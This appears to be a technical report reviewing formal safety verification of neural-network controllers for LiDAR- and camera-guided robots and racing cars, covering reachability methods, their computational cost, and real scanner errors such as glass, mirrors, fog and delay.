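The next task is to find which regions the robot can reach in one step from each region. For a given pair of regions, the program searches for a position in the first from which the network's command takes the robot into the second. The scan is affine in the position and the motion is linear, so only the network makes this calculation difficult.

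Each ReLU unit turns an input t into an output h. Sun and colleagues assign it a true-or-false variable b, with two rules:

- if b is true, then h = t and t ≥ 0;
- if b is false, then h = 0 and t < 0.

Once every b has a value, only linear equations and inequalities remain. A convex solver, which handles constraints whose solutions form a shape without dents, can then find a solution or show that none exists.

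A network with 32 units has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on-off patterns, too many to try one by one. *SMC* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) had introduced satisfiability modulo convex programming, which combines a convex solver with a Boolean solver (one that handles true-or-false variables). The Boolean solver proposes a pattern and the convex solver tests it. If the pattern is impossible, the convex solver returns a small set of constraints that contradict one another, and the Boolean solver rules out every pattern with the same contradiction. For instance, if two units can never both be on in a region, that eliminates a quarter of all patterns. The search ends when the convex solver finds a solution, which means the step is possible, or when no patterns remain, which means it is impossible.

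A more common approach, mixed-integer linear programming, uses a very large constant in the inequalities to switch each ReLU rule on or off. Sun and colleagues avoid this approach because large constants can make the computation numerically unstable.

Suppose the robot in the example has a badly tuned controller with a single ReLU unit. The controller ignores the west ray and drives the robot east by 2·max(0, r − 1) metres per step, where r is the east ray's reading. The program must check two patterns for each step.

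West of the crate, r = 3 − x. If the unit is on, x is at most 2 and the next position is x + 2·(2 − x) = 4 − x. This lies inside the crate, between 3 and 4, whenever x is at most 1, so a collision is possible from this region.

East of the crate, r = 6 − x. If the unit is on, x is between 4 and 5 and the next position is 10 − x. The robot would hit the east wall only if it started at x ≤ 4, and would land in the crate only if it started at x ≥ 6, so it does neither. If the unit is off, the robot stays where it is. No step from this region ends in a collision.

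### From single steps to unlimited time

The regions and the possible steps between them form a finite-state abstraction, a simplified model with a limited number of states. If the robot's state also includes velocity, the program divides the velocity range into small cells and pairs each cell with each region. For example, if there are 111 regions and the robot's velocity in each of two directions lies between −2 and 2 m/s, cells 0.5 m/s wide in each direction would give 64 velocity cells and 7,104 abstract states.

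The verifier starts with a model in which the robot can step from any abstract state to any other. It deletes a step only after proving it impossible, so every step the real robot can take stays in the model. If a check runs out of time, the verifier can leave the step in. It may then prove fewer starting states safe, but the proof remains valid.

The program finds unsafe starting states by working backwards. It first marks every state that contains an obstacle or the workspace boundary as unsafe. It then marks every state with a possible step into an unsafe state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process must stop because the number of states is finite. Every possible step from an unmarked state then leads to another unmarked state, so the set of unmarked states is invariant and the safety guarantee has no time limit.

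In the example, the crate and everything beyond the walls are unsafe at the start. The region west of the crate becomes unsafe in the first round. Both strips do too, because a robot that starts in either one at x = 4 or less runs into the east wall. Only the region east of the crate remains, so the program certifies 2 m² of floor.

The true safe area is 10 m² out of 23 m². West of the crate, for example, the robot crashes only if it starts within 1 m of the west wall, but the method rejects the whole region because part of it is unsafe. Extra cuts at x = 1 in that region and at x = 4 across both strips would recover the full 10 m².

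The program can also exclude safe starts because the model does not record where in a region the robot arrives. Suppose the robot can step from region P to region Q, and from one corner of Q into an obstacle. The program marks P as unsafe even if every run from P arrives at the opposite side of Q. For both reasons, the computed set is an under-approximation, meaning that every start in it is safe but it may leave out many other safe starts.

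### The cost of analysing the network

Each region limits the possible scans, and therefore which on-off patterns can occur. In a pre-processing stage, Sun and colleagues' program works out the impossible patterns for each region once, then reuses them in every check that starts there. In one region, a 32-neuron network with one hidden layer between input and output had only 11 possible patterns, which took 2.8 seconds to find.

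Sun and colleagues compare the 11 patterns with all 4.3 billion combinations, but most of those combinations could never occur. The scan depends only on the robot's position on the floor, so each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line across the region. Thirty-two lines can cut a flat surface into at most 529 pieces, so a network with all 32 units in its first layer can produce at most 529 patterns.

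Deeper networks were much harder to process. The table combines the results for patterns with those for single-step checks, which had a one-hour time limit.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible patterns | Pre-processing | Check with pre-processing | Check without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 43 s | 7.2 s | over 1 h |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 1.3 s | 0.1 s | 16 s |
| 2 | 82 | 33 | 108 s | 2.6 s | over 1 h |
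| 2 | 182 | 152 | 3.5 h | 194 s | over 1 h |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 5.7 s | 0.4 s | 389 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 3.5 h | 59 s | over 1 h |

For the 32-neuron network with three layers, pre-processing saves time even if the verifier needs only one check. The saving is less clear for the 62-neuron network, where pre-processing alone takes longer than the time limit for checks run without it, so any saving depends on reusing the result for many checks.

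The number of possible patterns also varies by region. For the 82-neuron network, it ranged from 3 to 55 across eight regions and was generally higher in larger ones. Pre-processing took about two minutes per region on average. At that rate, a map with 111 regions would take nearly four hours, and one with 142,487 regions would take about 200 days on one computer, although smaller regions might be quicker.

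Checking every pair of regions is a bigger obstacle. A map with 111 regions has 12,321 ordered pairs, and checking them at 2.6 seconds each would take about nine hours. The largest map has 20 billion pairs, which would take more than 1,600 years. To reduce the number of checks, Sun and colleagues also build a coarser map from a few of the rays. If the robot cannot reach a coarse region in one step, the program deletes the steps to all the small regions inside it at once.

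### From timings to safe regions

Neither version of the paper reports a complete safe set for any network. The results cover the number of regions, the pre-processing and the single-step checks. The theorem shows that the safe set is valid if the program finishes, but a valid set can be empty, and the experiments do not show how much of a realistic room the program would certify. *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems* (Sun, 2022) lists the same four results tables.

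*Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Khedr, 2021), by a co-author of the original paper, keeps the method of dividing the map but uses a new solver called PeregriNN. The solver fixes one ReLU unit at a time as on or off. It allows each unfixed unit any output within a triangle that contains the true ReLU outputs. If even this looser problem has no solution, the solver can discard every on/off pattern that shares the choices made so far. Otherwise, it next fixes the unit whose output is furthest from a valid ReLU value.

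Khedr tested ten networks with the same design, each trained to imitate example runs. On the finest of three divisions, with 98 regions, the number of safe regions ranged from 33 to 74 across the networks, so similar training can produce very different results. But "safe" here means only that no position in the region leads into an obstacle in the next step. A robot could move from a safe region to an unsafe one and crash on the second step, so these regions do not form the safe set of the original theorem either. The regions also differ in size, so the counts don't measure what share of the floor is safe.

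The new solver handled much larger networks. A step check for a network with a single hidden layer of 100,000 units took 69 seconds. Deeper networks were still a problem, and their times were erratic. A network with three layers of 256 units took nearly two hours, but one with four such layers took just over two minutes.

*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also divides the workspace of a LiDAR robot into cells, but adds a random disturbance to every step of the robot's motion. It then bounds the probability that the robot hits the boundary within a given number of steps. In the test, the method gave tighter bounds than an earlier one, even with large cells.

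### The conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the moments when the robot takes a scan. If the controller in the example multiplied by 3 instead of 2, a robot 0.5 m from the west wall would drive 4.5 m in one step and arrive on the far side of the crate. This run is safe under Sun and colleagues' definition because neither position is inside the crate. A region containing only such starting positions could pass the check.

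A safety margin can fix this. If the robot travels at most s metres between scans, every point on its path is within s/2 of one of the two scan positions. Enlarging the obstacles by s/2 is therefore enough, which means 12 cm for a robot that travels 24 cm per step. The definition also treats the robot as a single point, so the margin has to include the robot's radius. The enlarged obstacles should only define the unsafe area. The verifier still has to compute the scan from the original outlines, because the rays hit the real surfaces.

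If someone moves a chair that is on the map, the region boundaries that depend on its corners also move, and the stored formulas no longer match the scans. The formulas also assume ideal rays. Sun and colleagues say the method could handle bounded noise but leave this extension to future work. Missing reflections are a separate problem, which this report covers later with other sensor faults.

Rounding in the solver is another gap, which the published version acknowledges. If a small numerical error makes a step that the real robot can take look impossible, the program deletes that step, and the safe set may then include an unsafe start.

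The most restrictive conditions are that the LiDAR keeps a fixed heading and that the robot's equations of motion are linear. Some nonlinear robots qualify because a change of variables makes their equations linear, but their LiDAR must still keep a fixed heading. The racing car of Ivanov and colleagues meets neither condition, since its LiDAR turns with the car and its motion is nonlinear, so proving the car safe requires tracking the reachable set step by step.

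## Proving safety by tracking every reachable state

Ivanov and colleagues tracked the racing car's reachable set with a program called Verisig. Verisig works forwards from the starting states to compute what Manganaris and colleagues call a forward reachable set. Working backwards from the collisions gives a backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to them. Sun and colleagues' program marked its unsafe regions this way. Forward sets suit questions about one particular range of starting states, such as the racing car's.

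### How the car moves

The car's dynamics follow a bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one steered wheel and the two rear wheels as one fixed wheel. With position (x, y), speed v and heading θ, the equations are

dx/dt = v·cos θ

dy/dt = v·sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633·(0.2·(u − 4) − v)

dθ/dt = (v/0.45)·tan δ.

Here u is the throttle, δ is the steering angle and 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. Ivanov and colleagues fitted the other constants to the real car and fixed the throttle at 16, so the speed approaches 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 m/s. A car starting from rest reaches 96% of that speed in two seconds. The full model also includes a slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. They set this angle to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy.

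At top speed and the maximum steering angle of 15°, the car follows a circle of radius 1.7 m and turns by about 8° between decisions. When it is driving nearly straight, a 1° change in the steering angle changes the heading by about half a degree before the next decision.

### One formula per wall

In a hallway, ideal ray casting reduces to a short formula for each wall. Let φ = θ + α be the direction of a ray relative to the first hallway, with angles to the left counted as positive. In the corner of a right turn, the rays can reach four walls:

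| Wall | Directions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Left wall of the first hallway | φ > θ_L | d_left / cos(90° − φ) |
| Far wall of the next hallway | −90° < φ ≤ θ_L | d_far / cos φ |
| Near wall of the next hallway | θ_R < φ ≤ −90° | d_near / cos(180° + φ) |
| Right wall of the first hallway | φ ≤ θ_R | d_right / cos(90° + φ) |

Each d is the car's perpendicular distance to that wall. The angles θ_L and θ_R are the directions from the car to the outer and inner corners of the turn. All six quantities depend only on the car's position, and the heading enters only through φ. Elsewhere on the track, the car can reach fewer walls, and the same formulas apply with some rows left out.

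### Rays that graze a wall

Dividing by a cosine makes the readings of rays nearly parallel to a wall very sensitive to the heading. Suppose the car is 1 m from a wall. A ray that meets the wall head-on reads 1 m, and turning the car by one degree lengthens the reading by 0.15 mm. If the same turn moves a ray from 75° to 76° from the perpendicular, its reading grows by 27 cm, from 3.86 m to 4.13 m.

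This sensitivity can compound from step to step. If the heading is known only to within one degree, the verifier has to allow a 27 cm range of readings for the glancing ray. Those readings may produce a range of steering angles from the network, and every extra degree of steering uncertainty adds about half a degree of heading uncertainty by the next step. After several steps, the computed set can be much wider than the true one, even if the real car always steers back to the middle of the hallway.

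The verifier loses even more precision if it treats the rays as independent. Suppose the car squarely faces a wall 1 m away, and two rays pointing 60° to the left and right both read 2 m. Turning the car 1° either way raises one reading to 2.06 m and lowers the other to 1.94 m, so their sum stays within half a centimetre of 4 m. A verifier that stores only an interval for each ray must also consider scans in which both readings are long or both are short, although no heading produces them. It would allow the sum to vary by 24 cm. With 21 rays, a network can respond to these impossible scans with steering commands that the real car would never receive.

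### Polynomials with an error interval

Verisig preserves the relationships between quantities by representing each one with a Taylor model. A Taylor model of a function f on a set D consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. The polynomial describes how the quantity depends on the starting position, and the interval bounds the polynomial's error.

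Take a tanh unit whose input z lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A straight line through the midpoint gives

tanh z = 0.4621 + 0.7864·(z − 0.5) + e, with e between −0.0038 and 0.

The output varies by 0.157 over this range, but the error interval is only 0.0038 wide. If z is a polynomial in the car's starting position, substituting it into this formula gives the unit's output as a polynomial in the starting position too. Every ray and unit uses the same variables, so errors that cancel in reality can also cancel in the calculation. A higher-degree polynomial would narrow the interval but require storing and multiplying more terms.

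The first version of Verisig took a less direct route. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, noticed that the usual smooth units solve simple differential equations, which existing tools for physical systems could already handle. For tanh, define g(t) = tanh(t·z). Then

dg/dt = z·(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0.

At t = 1, g equals tanh z. This t is an artificial time inside the network, and the car's physical time does not advance while t increases.

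The equations turn the network into a hybrid system, which follows differential equations within each mode and can jump between modes. Each layer of the network becomes a mode in which all its units run from t = 0 to t = 1. A jump then applies the weights and constants of the next layer. After the last layer, the steering angle passes to the bicycle model, which runs for 0.1 s until the next scan. Converting the network this way introduces no error of its own.

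Flow*, an existing tool for hybrid systems, then computes Taylor models for the whole loop. It encloses the car's path between decisions as well as at them, so the proof also covers the time between scans, which Sun and colleagues' method does not. The reachable states can't be computed exactly, because no algorithm can decide reachability for every hybrid system.

Solving an artificial differential equation for every unit is slow. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) replaced this step with a direct Taylor formula like the one above. For one 21-ray racing-car network, verifying each piece of the starting range took less than an hour, while the original method took more than a day for some pieces.

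The tool NNV analyses the network and the vehicle in turn, converting between two kinds of set at each handover. In a car-following test with both tools tuned to similar running times, NNV's final sets were two to three times larger than Verisig's, probably because each conversion discards some of the dependence between the state and the command. The test had no LiDAR because NNV accepted only models without jumps.

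### When a ray may hit either of two walls

A single Taylor model cannot cover a ray that may hit either of two walls. Suppose a car drives down the middle of a 1.5 m wide hallway towards a right turn into another hallway of the same width. When the inner corner is 1 m ahead, it is 1.25 m from the scanner. A ray just to the right of the corner hits the near wall at 1.25 m, but a ray just to the left passes the corner and hits the far wall at 3.13 m. If the car's position is uncertain by a centimetre, a ray aimed near the corner may return either distance.

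When a ray could hit either of two walls, Verisig branches. It follows one path on which the ray hits the nearer wall and another on which it hits the farther one, and both must be safe. Near the outer corner, the two walls meet, so the reading does not jump, but its formula still changes and Verisig still has to branch.

Several rays may be uncertain at the same step, and each path can branch again at later steps, so verification time grows exponentially with the number of rays. If each of three rays could hit either of two walls, there are eight combinations. Only four are possible if all three rays are near the same corner, because the walls must appear in order from left to right. Even so, the paths can still multiply over 70 control steps.

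### Seven seconds in a hallway

The safety claim for the racing car covers a 20 cm range of starting positions, 0.3 m of clearance and 7 seconds of driving. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to reach top speed, turn the corner and drive to about the middle of the next hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and adjusts the network to earn more reward. They chose a reward that would also make the proof easier. The car earned 10 points for each step without a crash. Outside the turns, it also lost 0.05 times the square of its steering angle in degrees, which favoured smooth steering. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3. TD3 adds an extra network during training for stability.

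For the proof, they divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and verified each one separately. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. The times in the table are averages per piece.

| Training | Units per layer | Rays | Outcome | Width of pieces | Time per piece | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 networks verified | 0.2 cm | 1.1 h | 1.2–1.3 |
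| DDPG | 128 | 21 | None of 3 verified | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 verified | 0.5 cm | 1.3–2.4 h | 2.2–2.8 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 verified; the tool crashed on the third | 0.5 cm | 1.0–1.7 h | 1.6–1.8 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 98 of 100 pieces finished | 0.2 cm | 3.3 h | 2.2 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | Unfinished | – | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | Unfinished | – | – | – |

Seven of the twelve 21-ray networks passed. The slowest of them needed four days of computing in total for its 40 pieces, although the team's 80-core machine could run all the pieces at once. The 41-ray proof covers all but 4 mm of the 20 cm starting range, because two of its 100 pieces were still running when the team stopped them after 24 hours.

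Analyzing the neural network took up only 5% to 12% of the computing time in the successful cases. Most of the rest was spent on the models of the car and its LiDAR, and Ivanov and colleagues single out the sensor model as the harder part. Speeding up only the neural network analysis would therefore have saved little time.

A network's size was also a poor predictor of how hard it was to verify. Two of the larger TD3 networks took less time on average than two of the smaller ones because their runs branched less often. The networks that needed narrower pieces or failed altogether tended to be more sensitive to their inputs. In simulation, two of these produced very different paths from nearby starting points, and both later crashed repeatedly on the real car.

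### What smaller pieces achieve

Splitting the starting range into pieces helps because the error intervals shrink faster than the pieces. In the tanh example, halving the range of z to 0.45–0.55 reduces the error interval from 0.0038 to just under 0.001, about a quarter of its original width. Narrower pieces also leave fewer rays that could hit either of two walls. The whole range is proven safe only if every piece is proven safe.

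The racing-car problem was easy to divide because its starting states differed in only one coordinate. Halving the width of the pieces just doubled their number. A real car's starting heading would also be slightly uncertain, and dividing that uncertainty into 20 parts would turn 40 pieces into 800. And position may not be the most important coordinate to divide. In the car-following test, uncertainty about speed widened the computed sets much more than uncertainty about position did.

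The narrow starting range also means the proof can't be repeated around the track. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the track's regular layout to avoid verifying long runs. If every run ended in a state that matched one of the allowed starting states, but one hallway further on, the same proof would cover every later corner. But the car has sped up by the end of the 7 seconds, and its heading varies from run to run. A repeatable proof would need a starting range that includes those final speeds and headings.

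*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a piece can fail. A mixed piece contains both safe and unsafe starts, so no calculation can prove all of it safe, and the verifier has to cut it along the boundary between them. A loose piece contains only safe starts, but the computed reachable set is too wide to show this. The failed calculation looks the same in both cases, so Geng and colleagues run 1,000 quick simulations to estimate where the boundary lies and use the estimate to choose the cuts. A bad estimate wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because a piece passes only if its own reachable set does.

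### Faster tools, but no longer scans

Later tools reduced the error that builds up from step to step. Much of it comes from wrapping, which happens when a program encloses a tilted set in an upright box. A square turned by 45° needs an upright box with twice its area, and if the next step starts from that box, it includes the extra area. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, uses preconditioning, which describes the set in coordinates that follow its shape, and shrink wrapping, which absorbs the error interval into a slightly enlarged polynomial part. It also runs the calculations in parallel. Across ten test problems, it was up to 21 times faster than one competing tool and up to 268 times faster than another.

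*POLAR-Express* (2023) reports faster verification and tighter reachable sets than the six other tools it was compared with. It is fast enough for *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (2024) to use on a small LiDAR robot while the robot is driving.

The number of LiDAR rays in these proofs has not kept up with improvements in the tools. The largest LiDAR input in a closed-loop proof of this kind still appears to be the 41 rays used in the original racing-car study, less than 4% of a full scan. The 2021 article used 21 rays, as did *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Sun and colleagues divided a map for 298 rays, but did not verify a network with that many inputs.

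One reason may be that few tools can analyse the problem. In 2020, Ivanov proposed the 21-ray car as a shared benchmark for verification tools. The organiser who posts as ttj suggested in *2020 Benchmark Proposal* that it be left out that year, because probably only Verisig could analyse it. Ivanov had explained in the same discussion that the car's motion has no jumps but the LiDAR model always will.

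### Replacing a camera with an image generator

Researchers have verified controllers with thousands of inputs, but these controllers use cameras. No simple formula gives the picture a camera will take from a given state, so researchers train a second neural network to generate it. Joining it to the controller gives one large network that maps the state to a command. They can then analyse this combined network with the usual tools, without wall formulas or branching.

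In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak improve an earlier method that divided the state space into a grid. For each cell, the earlier method computed the range of possible commands, then combined the extreme states with the extreme commands. For an aircraft steering along a taxiway, this could pair a heading far to the left with a command to turn further left, even if the controller always corrects such a heading to the right. Cai and colleagues instead add the equations of motion to the network, so the calculation keeps track of which command belongs to which state.

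The earlier method also rounded the computed set outwards to whole grid cells after every step, which can greatly overestimate how far a car moves. In a braking example, the cells are 0.6 m long, and a car moving at up to 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm in a 0.05 s control step. But if any part of the set crosses into the next cell, the method includes the whole cell. The set can therefore advance by 60 cm per step, and a car that is almost standing still 60 m from an obstacle appears to reach it within about 100 steps.

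Cai and colleagues reduce the rounding by unrolling the loop, chaining two or three copies of the generator, controller and motion into one larger network and rounding only at the end. In the braking test, simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 grid cells. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the other cells safe. Two-step unrolling proved 384 safe, and three-step unrolling proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided. Longer chains took too long to analyse.

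Lowering the control rate from 20 to 5 decisions per second also helped the proof, because the car moved further between roundings. The undecided share fell from 39% to 3.5%. However, the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%, so part of the gain came with worse performance from the controller itself.

These generators take a few random numbers as well as the state, to represent variation in lighting or scenery. The verifier has to allow every value of those numbers, including values that can produce pictures no camera would take. Geng and colleagues removed the random numbers. Their generator, which they call a deterministic world model, generates one 96 × 96 pixel picture for each state. They trained it to be most accurate in the parts of the picture that affect the controller, and to produce pictures that lead to the same command as the real ones. Its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9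 to 69 times narrower than those from a generator that used random numbers, depending on the test.

The generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness on average. Geng and colleagues therefore split a loose piece along the coordinate that most changes the controller's commands over the whole run. This matters for coordinates that a single picture does not show. In a test with a pole balanced on a moving cart, the picture shows the cart's position but not its speed, which affects every later picture. Their rule left 8% of the starting set undecided, while a rule based only on the controller's immediate response left 86%. The racing car's scan also does not show the car's speed.

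All these proofs apply only to the generated pictures. Geng and colleagues compared runs using generated pictures with runs using the original ones and found an average difference below 1% of the state's range in three tests and about 4.5% in a braking test. These measurements do not bound the error in unsampled states, and Geng and colleagues leave extending the proofs to the real system for future work. Anyone can check the LiDAR wall formulas against a floor plan, which is an advantage, but they too describe an ideal sensor.

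Geometry can sometimes replace the trained generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides a picture into objects that move in known ways. For instance, if a robot arm's angle is between 40° and 45°, the arm's part of the picture rotates by a corresponding amount. The program computes upper and lower bounds for every pixel of each object, then combines the objects, accounting for which ones cover others. The bounds hold for every picture the model can produce.

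Experiments with this method used colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, each image has 30,000 input values, and computing the pixel bounds took between 4 and 26 seconds per control step. The reachable sets were useful for several steps and then became loose. The method also needs a scene that separates into objects with known movements, so it suits a simulated arm better than a busy corridor.

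### Repairing a controller that fails

If a proof fails because the controller is unsafe, dividing the starting set more finely will not help. By the last command before the collision, the car may already be going too fast to stop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore use the failed calculation to find an earlier point at which a different command would have prevented the collision.

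The ReachECO program repairs controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each. It computes the reachable set forwards until part of it meets an unsafe state, then tries other commands from the step before. If none works, it goes back another step and looks for a sequence of commands that stays safe for one step longer. When two repairs require different commands in the same cell, a solver looks for a combination that satisfies both, or the program goes back further. After each change, it recomputes the affected part of the reachable set. If the program reports success, the repaired controller has passed the full safety proof.

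In a simulated driving task, the original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 random trials, but the reachability calculation found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing its command in 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether those cells contained a rare fault or the computed set was merely too wide, and the random trials do not settle the question.

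For five controllers that keep a car behind a slower one, the program's set of reachable states stopped growing, so the repaired controllers are safe in the model for unlimited time. When controllers were instead trained further with a safety reward, each still collided at least once in tests, and some became much worse in general performance.

The method does not transfer directly to the racing car. It requires a controller that takes a few state variables as input and outputs a fixed command in each cell, whereas the output of the car's network varies smoothly with 21 LiDAR distances. A repair to a LiDAR controller would also have to be safe in every state that produces the same scan.

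## Testing the sensor model against a real scanner

The proofs for the racing car and for Sun and colleagues' mapped floor rely on ideal ray casting, in which a ray has no width, stops at the first surface it meets and returns the exact distance. Real scanners depart from this model in at least ten ways. Readings that are too short usually make a robot brake early, while dropped rays and readings that are too long hide obstacles. A test therefore has to record the direction of each error as well as its size.

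| Effect | Reported distance | How it shows in a scan | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark surface | Missing | A wall that appears only at short range | Every surface within range returns a distance |
| Mirror or polished metal | Too far or missing | A gap in a wall, or objects behind it | A ray ends at the first surface |
| Glass | Often too far | A pane that comes and goes | A ray ends at the first surface |
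| Beam wider than an edge | Near, far or in between | Points in mid-air behind an edge | A ray has no width |
| Multiple reflections | Too far | Deepened corners, ghost objects | Light goes straight out and back |
| Rain, fog, dust | Too near or missing | Scattered near points, shorter range | The air is empty |
| Object inside minimum range | Missing or wrong | An object that vanishes close up | Readings are valid from zero |
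| Motion during a sweep | Either way | Bent or slanted walls | All rays start from one position |
| Delay | Too far when approaching | A correct scan of an earlier position | The scan matches the present state |
| Another scanner | Either way | Stray points that change every sweep | Only the robot's state and surroundings matter |

### Dark, shiny and transparent surfaces

A dull surface scatters light in all directions, and only a small part returns to the scanner. If the surface is wider than the beam, the received power is proportional to

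ρ·cos φ / r²,

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, r is the distance and φ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. The greatest distance at which the scanner detects the surface therefore grows with √(ρ·cos φ). Hokuyo's 10-metre unit detects a surface that reflects 10% of the light up to 4 m away. By this formula it would lose a 2.5% surface beyond 2 m. It would also lose the 10% surface beyond 2.8 m if the ray arrived at 60° to the perpendicular.

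*Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) describes a laboratory set-up that could be used to test the sensor model. A 16-beam scanner faces a target with four strips that reflect 4.3%, 20%, 53% and 90% of the light. The experiment varied the distance and angle and measured the brightness of the returns. The same set-up could also show the distances and angles at which the scanner stops detecting each strip.

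A mirror or polished metal panel reflects the pulse off at an angle. If the pulse hits nothing else within range, the scanner gets no reading for that ray. If it hits another object and returns along the same path, the scanner measures the total path length and places the object that far straight ahead, behind the mirror. For example, a mirror 1.5 m ahead that deflects the beam onto a wall 2 m to the side produces a reading of 3.5 m. *MirrorGuard* (2026) notes that these phantom returns come from the scanner's own pulses and look like ordinary readings to the software. Someone who places a mirror deliberately can choose the most harmful spot, so fault rates from an ordinary building no longer apply.

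Glass lets most of a LiDAR's light through, so the scanner may measure the distance to something behind it. In *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, Rife and Li (2026) compared repeated readings along single rays from two rotating scanners mounted in fixed positions. One ray met a courtyard window about 11.2 m away, but only 3 of its 30 readings came from the window. The other 27 were longer and apparently came from the room behind, so a robot relying on that ray would usually fail to detect the window.

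Glass can also create ghosts, false objects that appear when light bounces more than once. *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a dataset for detecting them, includes ghosts from water and metal as well. A ghost in a 360° scan from a stationary scanner is often recognisable because the same scan contains the real object. On a moving robot, the real object is often out of view, so this check fails.

### Edges and corners

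A laser beam is a narrow cone, and one that spreads by 0.5° is 4.4 cm wide at 5 m. If part of the beam hits a near edge and the rest hits a wall behind it, the scanner may report either distance. *MVSim-SLAM-Bench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for LiDAR mapping, points out that it may also report a distance between the two. When the racing car nears a turn, one ray might hit both the inner corner at 1.25 m and the far wall at 3.13 m. Verisig follows one path for each wall, but a blended reading of 2 m fits neither wall's formula, so the proof doesn't cover it.

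On a slanted wall, the near and far sides of the beam's spot are at different distances from the scanner. For the same beam at 75° to the perpendicular, they differ by about 16 cm. *MVSim-SLAM-Bench* lists the resulting bias among its error sources, along with weaker echoes at grazing angles. The rays most sensitive to the car's heading are therefore less accurate.

Rife and Li report a standard deviation of 2 cm for thirty readings of a flat wall, even though a person was holding the scanner. In an inside corner, most readings agreed almost as well, but a few were about 10 cm too long. The ray's direction may have varied slightly from one turn of the scanner to the next, or the light may have bounced from one wall to the other before returning. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Readings of trees varied much more, by as much as 2 m along a single ray.

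Some scanners let the user choose whether to report the strongest echo or the last one. If the scanner reports the last echo, a wire fence in front of a wall could disappear from the scan. The setting therefore belongs in the sensor model, and a test under one setting is weak evidence of the model's accuracy under the other.

### Rain, fog and dust

Droplets and dust weaken the pulse on its way out and back. In uniform fog, this multiplies the received power by e^(−2σr), where r is the distance to the target in metres and σ is roughly 3 divided by the visibility in metres. If visibility is 50 m, a wall that the scanner can detect from up to 10 m away in clear air is detectable only from up to about 6.7 m. For a robot with a 0.1 s reaction time and 3 m/s² braking, this lowers the highest safe speed from 7.5 m/s to about 6 m/s.

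Thick patches of spray or dust close to the scanner can also return an echo. The scan then shows the patch as an obstacle and may miss the real obstacle behind it.

### Near, late and stray readings

Light from the outgoing pulse can scatter inside the housing and mask the echo from a very close object. A receiver that needs one billionth of a second to recover cannot measure anything closer than 15 cm. The ideal formula leaves out this lower limit, and the omission matters for a robot that docks or squeezes through doorways.

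The rays in a sweep also leave the scanner at different times. If a scanner turns steadily once every 25 milliseconds, the first and last rays of a 270° scan are about 19 milliseconds apart. In its tightest turn at top speed, the racing car moves 4.5 cm and turns 1.5° in that time. This changes most readings by no more than a few centimetres, but if the car is 1 m from a wall, the reading from a ray at 75° to the perpendicular changes by about 40 cm. Software can correct for this using the car's motion and the time each ray fired.

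A delayed scan was accurate when it was taken but is out of date when it reaches the controller. If it arrives 50 milliseconds late, a car approaching a wall at 2.4 m/s is 12 cm closer to the wall than the scan shows. Tests with a stationary car cannot reveal this error, however many scans they include.

A pulse from another scanner can register as an echo. If it arrives 20 nanoseconds after the scanner's own pulse, the ray reads 3 m regardless of what is in front of it. This should be rare, because a scanner with a 10 m range needs to detect echoes for only 67 nanoseconds after each pulse. Over the 1,081 rays of a 25-millisecond sweep, those intervals add up to about 0.3% of the time, which is the chance that a stray pulse arriving at a random moment would register. Two synchronized scanners could interfere with each other far more often.

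### The racing car in a real hallway

The racing-car team compared its ideal model with real scans before driving. The team parked the car in a known position and recorded several scans, as described in the published version of the study, *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020). More than 90% of the rays came within 5 cm of the model, excluding those that a shiny surface had deflected. The team thinks errors in measuring the car's heading caused most of the larger differences.

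That is good agreement for single rays, but the network uses 21 at once. If each ray had a 90% chance of being within 5 cm, independently of the others, all 21 would be within 5 cm in only 11% of scans. The comparison also leaves out the deflected rays, which later caused most of the problems.

The team then tested 12 networks on a car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the proof. Each network controlled the car for ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unchanged. A run lasted 7 seconds and counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This criterion is weaker than the verified property, which requires 0.3 m of clearance.

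Ivanov and colleagues' 2019 preprint and the published version disagree about which networks passed verification, and about one of the driving results.

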